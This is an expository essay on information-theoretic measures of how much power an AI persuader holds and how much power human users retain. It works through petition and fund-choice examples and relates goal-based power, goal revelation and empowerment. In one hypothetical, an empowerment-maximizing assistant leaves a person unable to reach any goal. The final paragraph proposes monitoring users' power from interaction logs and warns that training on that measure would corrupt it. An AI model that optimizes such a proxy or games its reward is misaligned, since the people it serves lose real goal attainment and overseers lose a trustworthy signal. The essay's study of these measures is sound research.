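The theories of persuasion need to know what the sender wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of power that needs only a list of goals someone might have. They want AI systems to protect human power, and they object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. Their measure is

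I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability, discounted for delay, that a person would attain goal g if they pursued it. The exponent ζ (zeta) gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty has three bits of power.

We can apply Heitzig and Potham's formula for human power to an AI persuader. We give the AI two possible goals, that the reader signs a petition or that the reader doesn't, and set ζ to 1 for simplicity. If the AI can attain either goal 60% of the time, its power is log₂(1.2), or 0.26 bits, while the capacity of the same channel is 0.029 bits. For two opposite goals, the power is log₂(1 + d), where d is the gap between the arms. When d is small, power grows roughly in proportion to d, while capacity grows roughly in proportion to d².

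With ζ at 2, the score depends partly on what readers would do without the AI. An AI with no influence scores −1 if half of all readers sign anyway, but −0.29 if 90% do, because one of its goals is then likely to come true by itself. To correct for this, researchers would have to subtract the score of an AI with no influence.

The formula also gives every listed goal equal weight. Causing a launch counts no more than changing a greeting, so the stakes affect the result only through the choice of which goals to list. For each goal, experimenters would have to instruct the AI to pursue it and record how often it succeeds.

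### From goals back to bits

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this measure to empowerment. They compare two ways for an assistant to respond to a person with four possible goals and three moves. In the first, the person can flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals, or leave them alone. The person has eight options per move and nine bits of empowerment, but can't attain any goal. In the second, the person can attain any of the goals with certainty but has only 3.7 bits of empowerment, so an assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the first.

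Between the two measures, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues place a third, which they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and what then happens. They prove that empowerment is an upper limit on goal revelation and that goal-based power sets a lower limit:

limit from goal-based power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

The lower limit is useful because goal revelation doesn't measure whether people got what they wanted. Suppose a person attains whichever of two goals they pursue 90% of the time, and the remaining outcomes reveal nothing about the goal. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the controls so that each goal produces the other's result, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds and the lower limit falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

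The measures also disagree in less contrived cases. In 1,000 simulated environments with 50 situations each, every outcome was a possible goal, so all influence was over things that could matter. The situation with the most empowerment still had the most goal revelation only 57.8% of the time.

The proof of this lower limit requires goals that can't be satisfied together. A second limit also covers overlapping goals and is easier to use in an experiment. It requires two numbers. P is how often the agent attains the goal it is pursuing, and q is how often the outcome satisfies a goal picked at random from the list. Goal revelation is then at least

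P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

Greubel and colleagues' experiment on investment funds supplies both numbers if we treat the chatbot as the agent. People chose the fund it promoted 87.2% of the time when that was the better fund and 65.6% of the time when it was the worse one, so P averages 76.4%. With two funds to choose from, q is 50%, so the limit is 0.21 bits, close to the 0.23 bits calculated directly from the shares. Because P is greater than q, we also know that people tended to choose the fund the chatbot promoted.

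The method would be more useful with more goals. Suppose researchers give an AI one of four petitions to promote, chosen at random, and readers can sign any number of them. If 30% sign the promoted petition and 15% sign a petition picked at random, the limit is 0.10 bits. The result applies only if the researchers choose the goals with equal probability, keep each one fixed during the conversation, and record whether each reader's actions satisfied each goal.

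These conditions are easy to meet when researchers write the AI's instructions. Outside an experiment, nobody may know which goal an AI is pursuing or whether it is on the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest calculating the limit from interaction logs to monitor how much power users retain. They warn against training an AI on it, because rewarding a system based on a measurement makes that measurement unreliable.
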